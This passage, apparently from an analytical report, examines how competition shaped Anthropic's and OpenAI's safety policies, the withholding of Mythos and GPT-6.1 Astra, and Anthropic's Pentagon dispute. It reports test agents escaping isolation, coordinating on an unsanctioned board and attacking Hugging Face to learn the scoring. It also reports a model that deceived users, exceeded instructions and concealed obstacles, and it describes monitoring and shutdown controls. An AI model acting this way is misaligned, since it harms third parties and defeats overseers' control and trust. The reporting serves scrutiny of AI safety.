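Neither post mentions a rival's safeguards or invokes the competitor clause. That counts against the simplest version of the erosion argument, because a company with a model this capable and that clause available had a strong reason to look for a careless rival, but it accepted delay instead.

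Two facts weaken the episode as evidence. First, another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing, so after that public failure a pause protected the company as well as everyone else. Second, the monitoring that might have caught the intrusion was not running on that model. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told the press this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

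OpenAI also set the requirements for Astra and then decided for itself that Astra met them, 25 days after first suspecting that the model was Critical. In 2025 the company had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but Astra reached it before OpenAI had done so.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was a basic set of protections. ASL-3 was stricter and meant mainly to stop people with modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined and planned to define them as it learned what more capable models could do.

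Under its if-then commitments, Anthropic could not train or deploy a model past a capability threshold until the next level of safeguards was ready. Nobody had yet designed the safeguards for the higher levels, so this pause commitment could in principle have halted the company for a long time.

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy already allowed the company to loosen its restrictions substantially, but only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments. Version 2.0, from October 2024, included a much wider exception in a footnote. If another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this created a serious risk for the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements because its model would add little further risk. It would then have to acknowledge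 the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI's clause, which came six months later, is based on much the same reasoning.

Anthropic also loosened several requirements for reasons unrelated to rivals. It keeps a public log of these changes (Anthropic, 2026), which makes them easier to judge than the unexplained edits by xAI and Google DeepMind. Version 2.0 of its policy raised the maximum time between full rounds of testing from three months to six, and replaced fixed tests with a broader argument that a model was far enough from a threshold. It also dropped a requirement to leave a sixfold safety margin in computing power between the models tested and the danger point. Anthropic admitted at the same time that it had finished one round of tests three days late, that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and that tests in one area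 were not designed to provide the sixfold margin.

Version 2.1, in March 2025, added a threshold for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes. It also dropped a promise to define the tests for each new safety level before building models at the level below. Anthropic called that promise unnecessary complexity.

Version 2.2 has the most awkward timing. Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, the same month it first activated ASL-3 protections. The standard no longer had to guard against sophisticated insiders, whereas previously it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the main danger was many users getting round the model's refusals, and that theft by an employee would do little to increase that danger. The argument is reasonable, but because Anthropic narrowed the standard just as it had to meet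 it, the company looks as if it fitted the rule to what it could do.

### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, is a complete rewrite of the previous version. Anthropic no longer promises to reduce its own models' risk to an acceptable level regardless of what others do.

| Subject | Versions 1 and 2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
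| Pause | No training or release without adequate safeguards | Delay required only in two situations that depend on rivals |
| Scope of the promise | Safeguards for Anthropic's own models, with exceptions for rivals' conduct | A company plan, plus recommendations for the whole industry that Anthropic does not promise to follow alone |
| Future safeguards | Lists of controls for each safety level, mostly unwritten above ASL-3 | A "strong argument" that the risk is contained |
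| Goals | Requirements to meet before going further | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, which are "not hard commitments" |
| Reporting | From 2024, reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months on all public models and some internal ones |
| Outside review | From 2024, expert input and a check on procedure | A check on procedure, plus public review of some Risk Reports |
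| Careless rivals | Permission to loosen safeguards, subject to conditions | No general pause to loosen, but a duty to explain any reliance on rivals' risk |

Anthropic's own plans differ most from its recommendations for the industry at the highest levels of capability. For models that help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to keep its ASL-3 protections or better, and expects to meet its own industry recommendation. For models that could help expert teams create something far worse than Covid-19, it recommends security for the industry roughly equal to SL4, the second-highest level on a scale from the research organisation RAND. Its own plan is to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses and to advise policymakers.

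For AI that can automate the work of large research teams, Anthropic's plan for itself includes security research projects, full logs of its development work, tests of the model's behaviour and better internal attempts to break its safeguards. These are substantial tasks, but its recommendation for the industry calls for more: a strong argument that neither users, people who steal the models, employees nor the models themselves will cause a catastrophe. Anthropic makes firm promises only about models it already knows how to protect, and writes that it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees" about AI this advanced.

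Some parts of version 3.0 are stricter than before. A Risk Report must assess the overall danger and explain why the benefits justify it. If Anthropic relies on the argument that rivals' models are just as dangerous, it must describe how its models and protections compare with theirs, how much that comparison affected its decision, and what it did to encourage regulation. In such cases, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, must now approve the report along with the chief executive and safety officer.

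The rules for outside reviewers are also better than usual in this industry. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. They see a nearly complete version of the report and can publish criticism as long as they disclose nothing confidential. SaferAI found in 2025 that no company promised to let evaluators publish without interference, and Anthropic's rules come close to such a promise. But Anthropic only has to arrange a full review when a report both covers a model able to speed up research dramatically and omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important.

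### Commitments that depend on rivals

An appendix to version 3.0 lists three situations in which other companies' conduct changes what Anthropic must do. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its AI-research threshold, which uses the same measure, so these commitments may soon matter in practice.

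If Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and release until it can. This duty lasts only as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a lead allows a company to be more cautious only while it lasts, and pausing uses it up.

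If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have a highly capable model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it must match or exceed their overall protection, even if that means delaying its own models. If a single competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it must make a significant effort to match that safeguard, but it need not delay anything.

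The appendix requires no delay in a close race where at least one competitor is careless. Holding back puts a company at the greatest disadvantage in such a race, which is also when an unconditional pause would have been most useful.

OpenAI's clause requires it to keep its safeguards unless it can confirm that a rival has been careless, whereas Anthropic's appendix requires it to delay in a close race only if it has strong evidence that all its rivals have been careful. Neither company can see much of what happens inside the other, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies. Without that information, OpenAI must keep its safeguards, but Anthropic does not have to delay.

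The word "all" also makes Anthropic's condition hard to satisfy. Suppose Anthropic has four serious rivals and thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that each can show it has contained the risk. If those chances are independent, the chance that all four can do so is only about 66 per cent, which is hardly strong evidence.

### Changes since February 2026

Anthropic issued three further versions by the end of May 2026, and none restored the pause commitment. Version 3.1, on 2 April, stated more clearly that the company can pause whenever it thinks it appropriate. Anthropic had always had that freedom, and stating it does not create a commitment that outsiders can hold the company to.

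The same version settled an ambiguity in the AI-research threshold. Readers had pointed out that doubling the rate of progress could mean either that AI capabilities as a whole improve twice as fast or that each researcher gets twice as much done. Anthropic chose the first meaning and described the change as minor, but the threshold is probably harder to reach under that meaning, because progress depends on computing power as well as researchers' productivity.

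Version 3.2, on 29 April, gave the trustees the power to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers. Version 3.3, on 26 May, revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons and changed how Anthropic reports on individual models between Risk Reports. According to Anthropic's log, none of the three updates altered the commitments about competitors.

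Anthropic also reported in April that it had met two of its Roadmap goals by launching ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. It sensibly replaced the first goal with more detailed goals for the projects themselves, since launching a research project is much easier than making it work.

### Why Anthropic gave up the pause

In the post that introduced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for the change, and the policy adds a fourth.

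Capability thresholds were much less clear than Anthropic had expected. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those results do not show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models had arrived by the time such studies finished. The company had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other developers and governments to act, but few were persuaded because the evidence was so uncertain.

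This is a good explanation of why the thresholds failed to produce agreement, but a weaker reason to drop the pause. Anthropic had already dealt with uncertainty by applying the stronger safeguards when it could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold.

Governments also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Its original plan had relied on them to help with the highest levels of protection. The company describes a political climate that favours competitiveness and growth, with little US federal progress on safety. But in the same post it counts laws in California, New York and the European Union among the policy's successes, so its disappointment is mostly with the federal government.

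Some of the safeguards may also be impossible for any single company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites RAND's judgment that SL5, the security level meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have made its higher safety levels easy to meet by defining them differently, but thought this would defeat their purpose. That choice deserves some credit, since a quiet redefinition would have attracted far less criticism.

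Yet the original policy already required Anthropic to pause if safeguards were not ready. The impossibility of a safeguard justifies abandoning the pause only if pausing is worse than continuing without the safeguard, so the argument for dropping it depends on Anthropic's fourth reason. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence the outcome. The world could end up less safe than if nobody had paused.

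The argument is plausible where a pause would be long and rivals are close behind. Some safety research requires access to the strongest models, and a company that falls far behind will have less influence over customers and governments. But the argument depends on the assumption that rivals would not slow down in response to a pause. Askell and colleagues expect trust between firms to be self-reinforcing. If so, a visible pause might make a rival more likely to pause, and publicly giving up the promise might make it less likely to.

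The argument also assumes that the company making it is more careful than its rivals, which every developer can believe about itself. If five companies each decide that a pause would hand the lead to someone less responsible, none of them pauses, even if all five would have preferred to. Anthropic itself describes its position as a collective action problem. It would prefer that outside bodies decide which developers must prove their systems safe and whether the proof is good enough. Until such bodies exist, the argument gives Anthropic a reason to keep going in almost any close race.

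### The charge of broken trust

Critics see the rewrite as a broken promise. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026), the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its commitment to pause unilaterally. Signers included Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, and the Center for AI Safety counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

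The signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster. People with such different aims are unlikely to have agreed on what Anthropic should do instead, so the statement is better evidence of damage to the company's reputation than of what a good policy would contain. A reputation for care attracts staff and customers, which is one business reason to keep safeguards, and a company that gives up its best-known safety promise risks some of that reputation.

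A company can sincerely believe both that a technology is dangerous and that leaving it to others would be worse. Anthropic has always justified its existence partly in this way, so the accusation of hypocrisy is weaker than it sounds. The criticism about the pause is harder to answer. A promise to stop is valuable because it still binds a company when stopping would hurt its business, and outsiders who relied on this one had no way to enforce it. Anthropic published its reasons, kept the old versions online and changed the policy through the procedure it had set out. The change was therefore honest, but it leaves outsiders with little reason to expect the company to keep any later promise once it finds that promise unworkable.

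### Evidence for a race to the top

Anthropic also argues that the policy worked. To comply with ASL-3, it built classifiers, separate models that check users' questions and the main model's answers and block dangerous content about weapons. It activated the full set of protections in May 2025 and has kept improving them. It also says the policy made important safeguards a requirement for launch, which spurred its staff to finish them sooner.

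This is Anthropic's own account, and nobody can observe what it would have built without the policy. The timing of version 2.2 gives the claim some indirect support, because a company has no need to narrow a requirement that doesn't constrain it. But Anthropic also reports that it could implement ASL-3 at "reasonable costs", so this was not a hard test of the policy.

If the claim is right and safeguards got built because a launch depended on them, then the Roadmap goals in version 3.0 that no launch depends on should put less pressure on the company. Anthropic expects public grading to create similar pressure, and promises to try not to lower a goal just because the company has missed it. The embarrassment of a bad grade can motivate a company, but probably less reliably than a rule that delays a product.

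Other companies did copy Anthropic. Eleven of the twelve safety policies that METR compared belong to other developers, though most of these followed the Seoul pledge. OpenAI's framework provides more direct evidence. OpenAI notes in the footnotes that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel those in Anthropic's updated policy, and that Meta's policy partly informed OpenAI's criteria for choosing which risks to track. Here competitors were reading each other's rules and adopting useful parts, as the idea of a race to the top predicts.

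They may have adopted the exceptions in the same way. The version of Anthropic's policy whose reports OpenAI credits as a parallel also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protection. Six months later OpenAI had a similar provision, improved by a requirement to stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI may not have copied it, since two companies facing the same problem could easily reach the same answer, but the resemblance suggests that a safety policy can spread through an industry together with its exceptions.

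### Whether competition defeated the pledge

Anthropic's pledge always had conditions. From October 2024 at the latest, the policy's footnotes included an exception that might release the company from its own requirements if a rival was careless. Anthropic described the policy in firmer terms than the text supported. Its summary of version 2.0 mentions the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards but leaves out the exception.

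But Anthropic did not use that exception in February 2026. To use it, the company would have had to identify a developer that had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protections. Version 3.0 names no such developer and says the situation Anthropic fears, in which a careful company pauses while careless ones move ahead, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic gave up the pledge because it expected that situation to arise, and so lost the protection the pledge would have offered in the meantime. So the fact that the old policy was "always conditional" is a poor defence of the new one.

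It is harder to tell how far competition was responsible. Anthropic had been easing its requirements since 2024 for reasons of convenience and scientific uncertainty, with no rival involved. But Anthropic's explanation still depends on competition. If a company with no rivals found a safeguard impossible to build, it could wait until someone worked out how. Unclear thresholds and slow governments make that wait longer, but it looks dangerous only because there are competitors.

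In one version of the two-firm game, doubt about a rival's restraint was enough to make a firm cut its safeguards. Better information could reduce that doubt, and both companies' policies take such information into account. Anthropic promises to delay if it has strong evidence that its competitors are careful, and OpenAI promises not to loosen its safeguards until it has confirmed that a competitor is not careful. Neither policy specifies what a rival would have to disclose to count as careful.

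## Two models held back from release: Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each kept a new model off the general market and gave safety as the reason. In April, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that would use it to defend software. In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned launch. As far as is publicly known, no law required either decision, so the two decisions are the best evidence yet that a frontier developer will give up sales for safety. But both companies still had other models to sell, and each was selling a comparable product within months.

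### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that is unusually good at attacking software. In Anthropic's tests, it found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws a program's makers don't yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic explains in the system card, the technical report it publishes with each major model, that this ability would help attackers if the model were available to everyone. It therefore gave the model to a small number of partners so that defenders could use it first.

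Anthropic also worried that the model might damage the company's internal systems, so for the first time it held a 24-hour review before letting staff use an early version widely. Staff began using it on 24 February, the day the safety policy without a pause commitment took effect.

Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements", according to a footnote in the system card. The card's summary covers four catastrophic risks under the policy: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned models and automated research. The list does not include cyberattacks, which OpenAI's policy does cover. Anthropic judged that catastrophic risk remained low.

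Anthropic could have released Mythos to everyone without breaking its policy, and it could do so with its next model. The decision to hold Mythos back is therefore good evidence about the judgment of Anthropic's management in April 2026, but weak evidence about whether written promises hold.

Critics say that Anthropic did break a smaller promise. Its policy says that when it releases a model significantly more capable than those in its last Risk Report, it must publish a discussion of how the new model changes the assessment. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos* argues that the company failed to do this when required. The system card of 7 April contains such a discussion, so the dispute is about timing and depends on when the model counts as publicly deployed. If the critics are right, Anthropic was late with an easy disclosure it had promised, in the same weeks that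 it took the commercially costly step of withholding Mythos, which it had not promised to do.

### The terms of Project Glasswing

Anthropic called the restricted release Project Glasswing. The 11 launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft, and Anthropic gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In *Claude Project Glasswing*, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. It charged $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that a customer sent to the model, and $125 per million that the model produced.

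Access then widened in steps.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use a model of this class |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's own staff |
| 7 April | Roughly 50 partner organisations |
| 2 June | About 150 more, in over 15 countries |
| By 1 September | The public, through a version with safeguards called Fable; vetted organisations, through Mythos 5.1 |
| November | Security teams and life scientists who pass Anthropic's checks, through Mythos 5.2 |

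Anthropic did not control all of this timetable, because a US export-control directive suspended access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for a time.

The credits cost Anthropic less than their face value, since it only has to supply the computing power behind them. They also gave large companies a reason to build the model into their work. Anthropic mainly gave up the chance to sell its strongest model to everyone else, for just under five months at most. It continued to sell its Opus models and launched Claude Security, a product that uses its public models to scan customers' code. Whether the programme made or lost money depends on how much the partners bought beyond their credits.

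The price has since fallen by 68 per cent. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the current model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Early customers paid over three times as much for a weaker model, so scarcity may have made up for some of the revenue lost to lower volume.

The delay was meant to give defenders time, but they found flaws much faster than they could fix them. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about two months, and that the bottleneck was verifying, disclosing and patching them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) covered a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI, and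 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Patches that companies make privately to their own code may never appear in that ledger, so the true number of fixes is probably higher. Even so, a few months' head start was clearly too short for many maintainers of open software.

### How soon rivals caught up

On 2 June Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, but OpenAI needed less time. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, gave the company's first warning about Astra. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, just under five months after Glasswing began, and released a specialised product, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November.

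On one cybersecurity benchmark, Anthropic reports 76.3 per cent for Mythos 5.2, 61.7 per cent for the earlier Mythos 5.1 and 61 per cent for GPT-6 Cyber. The two companies' scores come from different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests OpenAI was one model generation behind in November. OpenAI had argued in a cybersecurity action plan that such abilities would not stay with a few American companies for long.

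In the announcement confirming Astra's Critical rating, OpenAI also restricted its model, reserving the most advanced cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. It expected Astra's safeguards to cause customers more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted. The simplest version of the erosion argument predicts that the second company to reach this level of ability will undercut the first by selling it without limits. OpenAI did not do so, though it may have either copied Anthropic or reached the same decision independently.

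Competition may still have hastened the release of Fable, Anthropic's public version. In June the company wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. Fable was on sale within three months, and the newsletter writer thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called it the best publicly available model. Its successor, Fable 5.1, came out two days before GPT-6 Astra, according to Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM Highlights* (2026).

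Anthropic may have built the safeguards that quickly because it could not sell the model widely without them, or it may have lowered its standard for them as OpenAI approached. The dates fit both explanations. Anthropic does keep two versions of the same underlying model, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and safeguards on Fable block or limit its work in risky areas. The safeguards seem to have little effect on ordinary use. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3.

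### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's decisions followed a public failure in July 2026, when AI agents it was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company had reduced the agents' safeguards to measure their full ability, and that nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

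METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so rules that apply only when a company launches a product could not have prevented it.

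The direct cost was small for a company of OpenAI's size. In *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), experts estimated that OpenAI spent $4 million to $15 million on computing power to investigate. The slowdown that followed, which included the two-week training pause and the hold on the largest run, was probably more expensive. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. Work on products for customers continued throughout.

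This was the first time OpenAI had paused part of its development for safety reasons. It told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the break-in, but its announcement lists the incident and Astra's hacking ability as the two developments that made the changes more urgent.

Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes during testing, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), most came from Mythos 5 and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet only OpenAI announced a pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had insisted days earlier that its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down.

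According to Askell and colleagues' account of trust, a visible pause can encourage a rival to pause too, but this did not happen in August. Anthropic had accepted limits on selling Mythos, yet it kept developing Mythos's successors while OpenAI, its main rival, had stopped part of its own training. Anthropic may have sincerely believed that its controls were better, but any developer can believe that about its own controls.

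### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had a warning before the break-in drew most of the attention. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes a model trained to work on long tasks. Limited use by staff exposed kinds of failure that pre-release testing had missed, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests. It attributed the problem partly to the model's persistence, because a model that keeps trying has more chances to do something nobody wanted.

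GPT-6.1 Astra had a similar fault. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), relaying a Wall Street Journal report, states that OpenAI planned to launch the model in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool. The model was supposed to handle more complex tasks with less human help. OpenAI's researchers raised concerns during internal testing, and on 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release it.

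Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking back. According to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), the model had also become more persistent, and OpenAI had to weigh that improvement against unauthorised behaviour. This persistence seems to have made the model both more useful and harder to control.

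A second training pause was already under way. On 20 September, an agent in training had reached an outside chatbot from an environment that should have been cut off from the internet. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's later account, OpenAI's monitoring detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began to check it three minutes later, and staff stopped the work after two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers.

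The new monitoring had worked, but staff appear to have responded slowly. Under the procedure OpenAI announced in August, teams should pause an activity if they cannot dismiss a top-priority alert about it as a false alarm within 30 minutes. Unless this alert had a lower priority, staff took several times as long as the rule allowed.

### Stricter requirements, and a replacement

On the day it confirmed the shelving, OpenAI also published guidelines for future training, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its long-term aim is a "safety case", the kind of evidence-based argument about risk used in aviation and nuclear power, though it admits that it cannot yet match those industries' rigour.

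OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, set out requirements for three stages and said the requirements were slowing the company's releases.

- **Research.** Training takes place without an internet connection, and OpenAI monitors all use of frontier models. A central control can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.
- **Use by staff.** A model must pass tests of its behaviour, and of how easily OpenAI can monitor it, before it can work with internal messages, source code and the open internet.
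- **Public release.** OpenAI runs further safety tests, publishes the results and brings in outside testers for its most capable models.

A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may halt training or withhold release. These rules cover the period before launch much better than most safety policies do, and the break-in showed why that matters. But OpenAI's own staff run the reviews, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. OpenAI also wrote the rules and can change them freely.

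The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out the same month. OpenAI reported that it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests it was more likely to fail to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's system card also records more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated, which makes good test results harder to trust. These comparisons suggest that the new model behaves roughly as well as one already on sale. Outsiders can't tell from them how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of OpenAI's standard, or how much OpenAI had to change to meet it.

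### What the companies gave up

| | Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Help for cyberattackers | Cyberattacks, by users or by the model itself | Deception and exceeding instructions |
| Did the safety policy require action? | No | Yes, at the Critical level | OpenAI cited its standards for safety and alignment |
| Length of delay | Just under five months, at most, to a public version with safeguards | 27 days from first warning to first release | One or two months until GPT-6.2 Astra |
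| Sales in the meantime | Mythos to partners, Opus to everyone | OpenAI's earlier models | GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna |

OpenAI gave up all sales of GPT-6.1 Astra, while Anthropic gave up only some sales of Mythos, though probably for longer. Anthropic could still sell Mythos to organisations it trusted, because the danger lay mainly in who used it. OpenAI had no obvious group of safe customers for a model that deceives its users. But it had plenty of other products. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models the week before the cancellation.

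OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra even though the company trailed competitors on at least one measure. When GPT-6 Astra launched, the software developer Simon Willison noted that it scored 61 on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, five points below Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and also behind a new model from Meta. In the race experiment with human participants, players who were behind tended to make unsafe choices. OpenAI's decision to delay an upgrade while behind counts in favour of the view that safeguards can hold, though a year-long delay would have been stronger evidence.

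### Reasons other than safety

Both decisions also made business sense. Several ordinary motives pointed the same way as safety, though some fit one company better than the other.

Concern for reputation could explain both decisions. When Anthropic announced that its model was too dangerous for general sale, it also advertised how good the model was. OpenAI needed to avoid another embarrassment. In early September, Fortune (2026) reported evidence that a different group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had not disclosed it. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra became public the day before OpenAI's developer conference and a White House meeting of AI executives, when it would have been difficult to defend a deceptive new product.

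Legal risk matters more in OpenAI's case. A company that releases a model after its own tests have shown unauthorised behaviour leaves a written record that it knew of the problem. OpenAI had recently disclosed that agents had accessed government websites without permission, members of Congress were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill, and California later sued over the break-in. Anthropic would have faced some of the same risk if criminals had used a freely available Mythos, but a court would have found it harder to trace a given attack to one model.

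Scarce computing power might explain part of Anthropic's decision, but it explains the terms of the release poorly. The high launch price suggests that Mythos was expensive to run, and a limited release needs fewer chips, so scarcity may have made the restriction cheaper for Anthropic. But a company that is only short of chips can raise the price or put customers on a waiting list, without choosing buyers for the importance of the software they maintain, requiring them to meet security standards, or giving away $100 million in credits.

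Demand from enterprise customers explains much of OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Businesses that let an agent work in their own systems would pay more for one that doesn't lie about its work or exceed its instructions, and that kind of premium makes caution profitable in the two-firm game. OpenAI could therefore have shelved the model purely to protect sales.

The harm from Mythos would have fallen mostly on strangers, so Anthropic's restraint is the better test of whether a company will protect people who do not pay it. But Anthropic also had good commercial reasons not to give the public a tool for breaking into its partners' products. Apple, Google and Microsoft write much of the software that attackers would have targeted, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services.

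These motives limit what we can predict from the two cases, though they don't show that either company was insincere. We can expect a firm with such motives to be careful when a danger is visible, likely to damage its customers or partners, and fixable within a few months. We can't tell from either case what it would do about a danger that is uncertain, falls on outsiders and might take years to solve, the situation Anthropic's old pause commitment was meant to cover.

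### Investors and control

Both companies made these decisions while preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026, and OpenAI has postponed its offering. Public shareholders could make caution harder, because a delayed product may cost them money and they can normally vote against the directors who allowed the delay.

Anthropic's share structure largely removes that threat. Fortune's October 2026 account of the company's filing describes two protections. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost all other matters, a single share, which the seven co-founders hold through a company, carries 50.1 per cent of the vote. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, and they can do so without losing that vote. Even if every public shareholder wanted Anthropic to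 release a future model like Mythos to everyone, they could not force it to.

The protection has limits. The founders' control ends once fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but the company's rules allow it to be amended. Investors can also apply pressure without voting. If they sell their shares after a release is delayed, the price falls, Anthropic raises less money in its next share sale, and employees who own stock become poorer. Anthropic cannot ignore this pressure for long because it must keep buying computing power.

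The listing is only weak evidence of whether caution helps a company commercially. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, and the Associated Press reported a first-day rise of 17 per cent, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, implying that the buyers got only about 5 per cent of it. They knew that Anthropic had restricted its strongest model, and this evidently did not deter them. But they also bought nine days after the company disclosed that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, and one day after the Center for AI Safety published its statement calling Anthropic unsafe. The shares fell below the offer price within a week and stood about 45 per cent above it by 4 December. With swings that large, nobody can isolate how much investors paid for caution, if anything.

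OpenAI's postponed listing keeps public shareholders out for now, but its private investors also benefit from early releases. At both companies, the people protected from shareholders can still loosen safeguards themselves. Anthropic had a trust and no public shareholders when it gave up its pause commitment in February 2026 because of what it expected its rivals to do.

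## Anthropic's limits on military use and its dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic drop its last two limits on military use of its model, Claude. When Anthropic refused, the government ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products and labelled it a supply chain risk. By September the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. Like any customer, the government could buy from someone else, but it could also use its powers as a state to punish the refusal.

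### What the Pentagon asked for

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the military were already looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the military used the model.

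In autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a new military platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every limit and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth extended the demand beyond Anthropic by ordering that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" wording.

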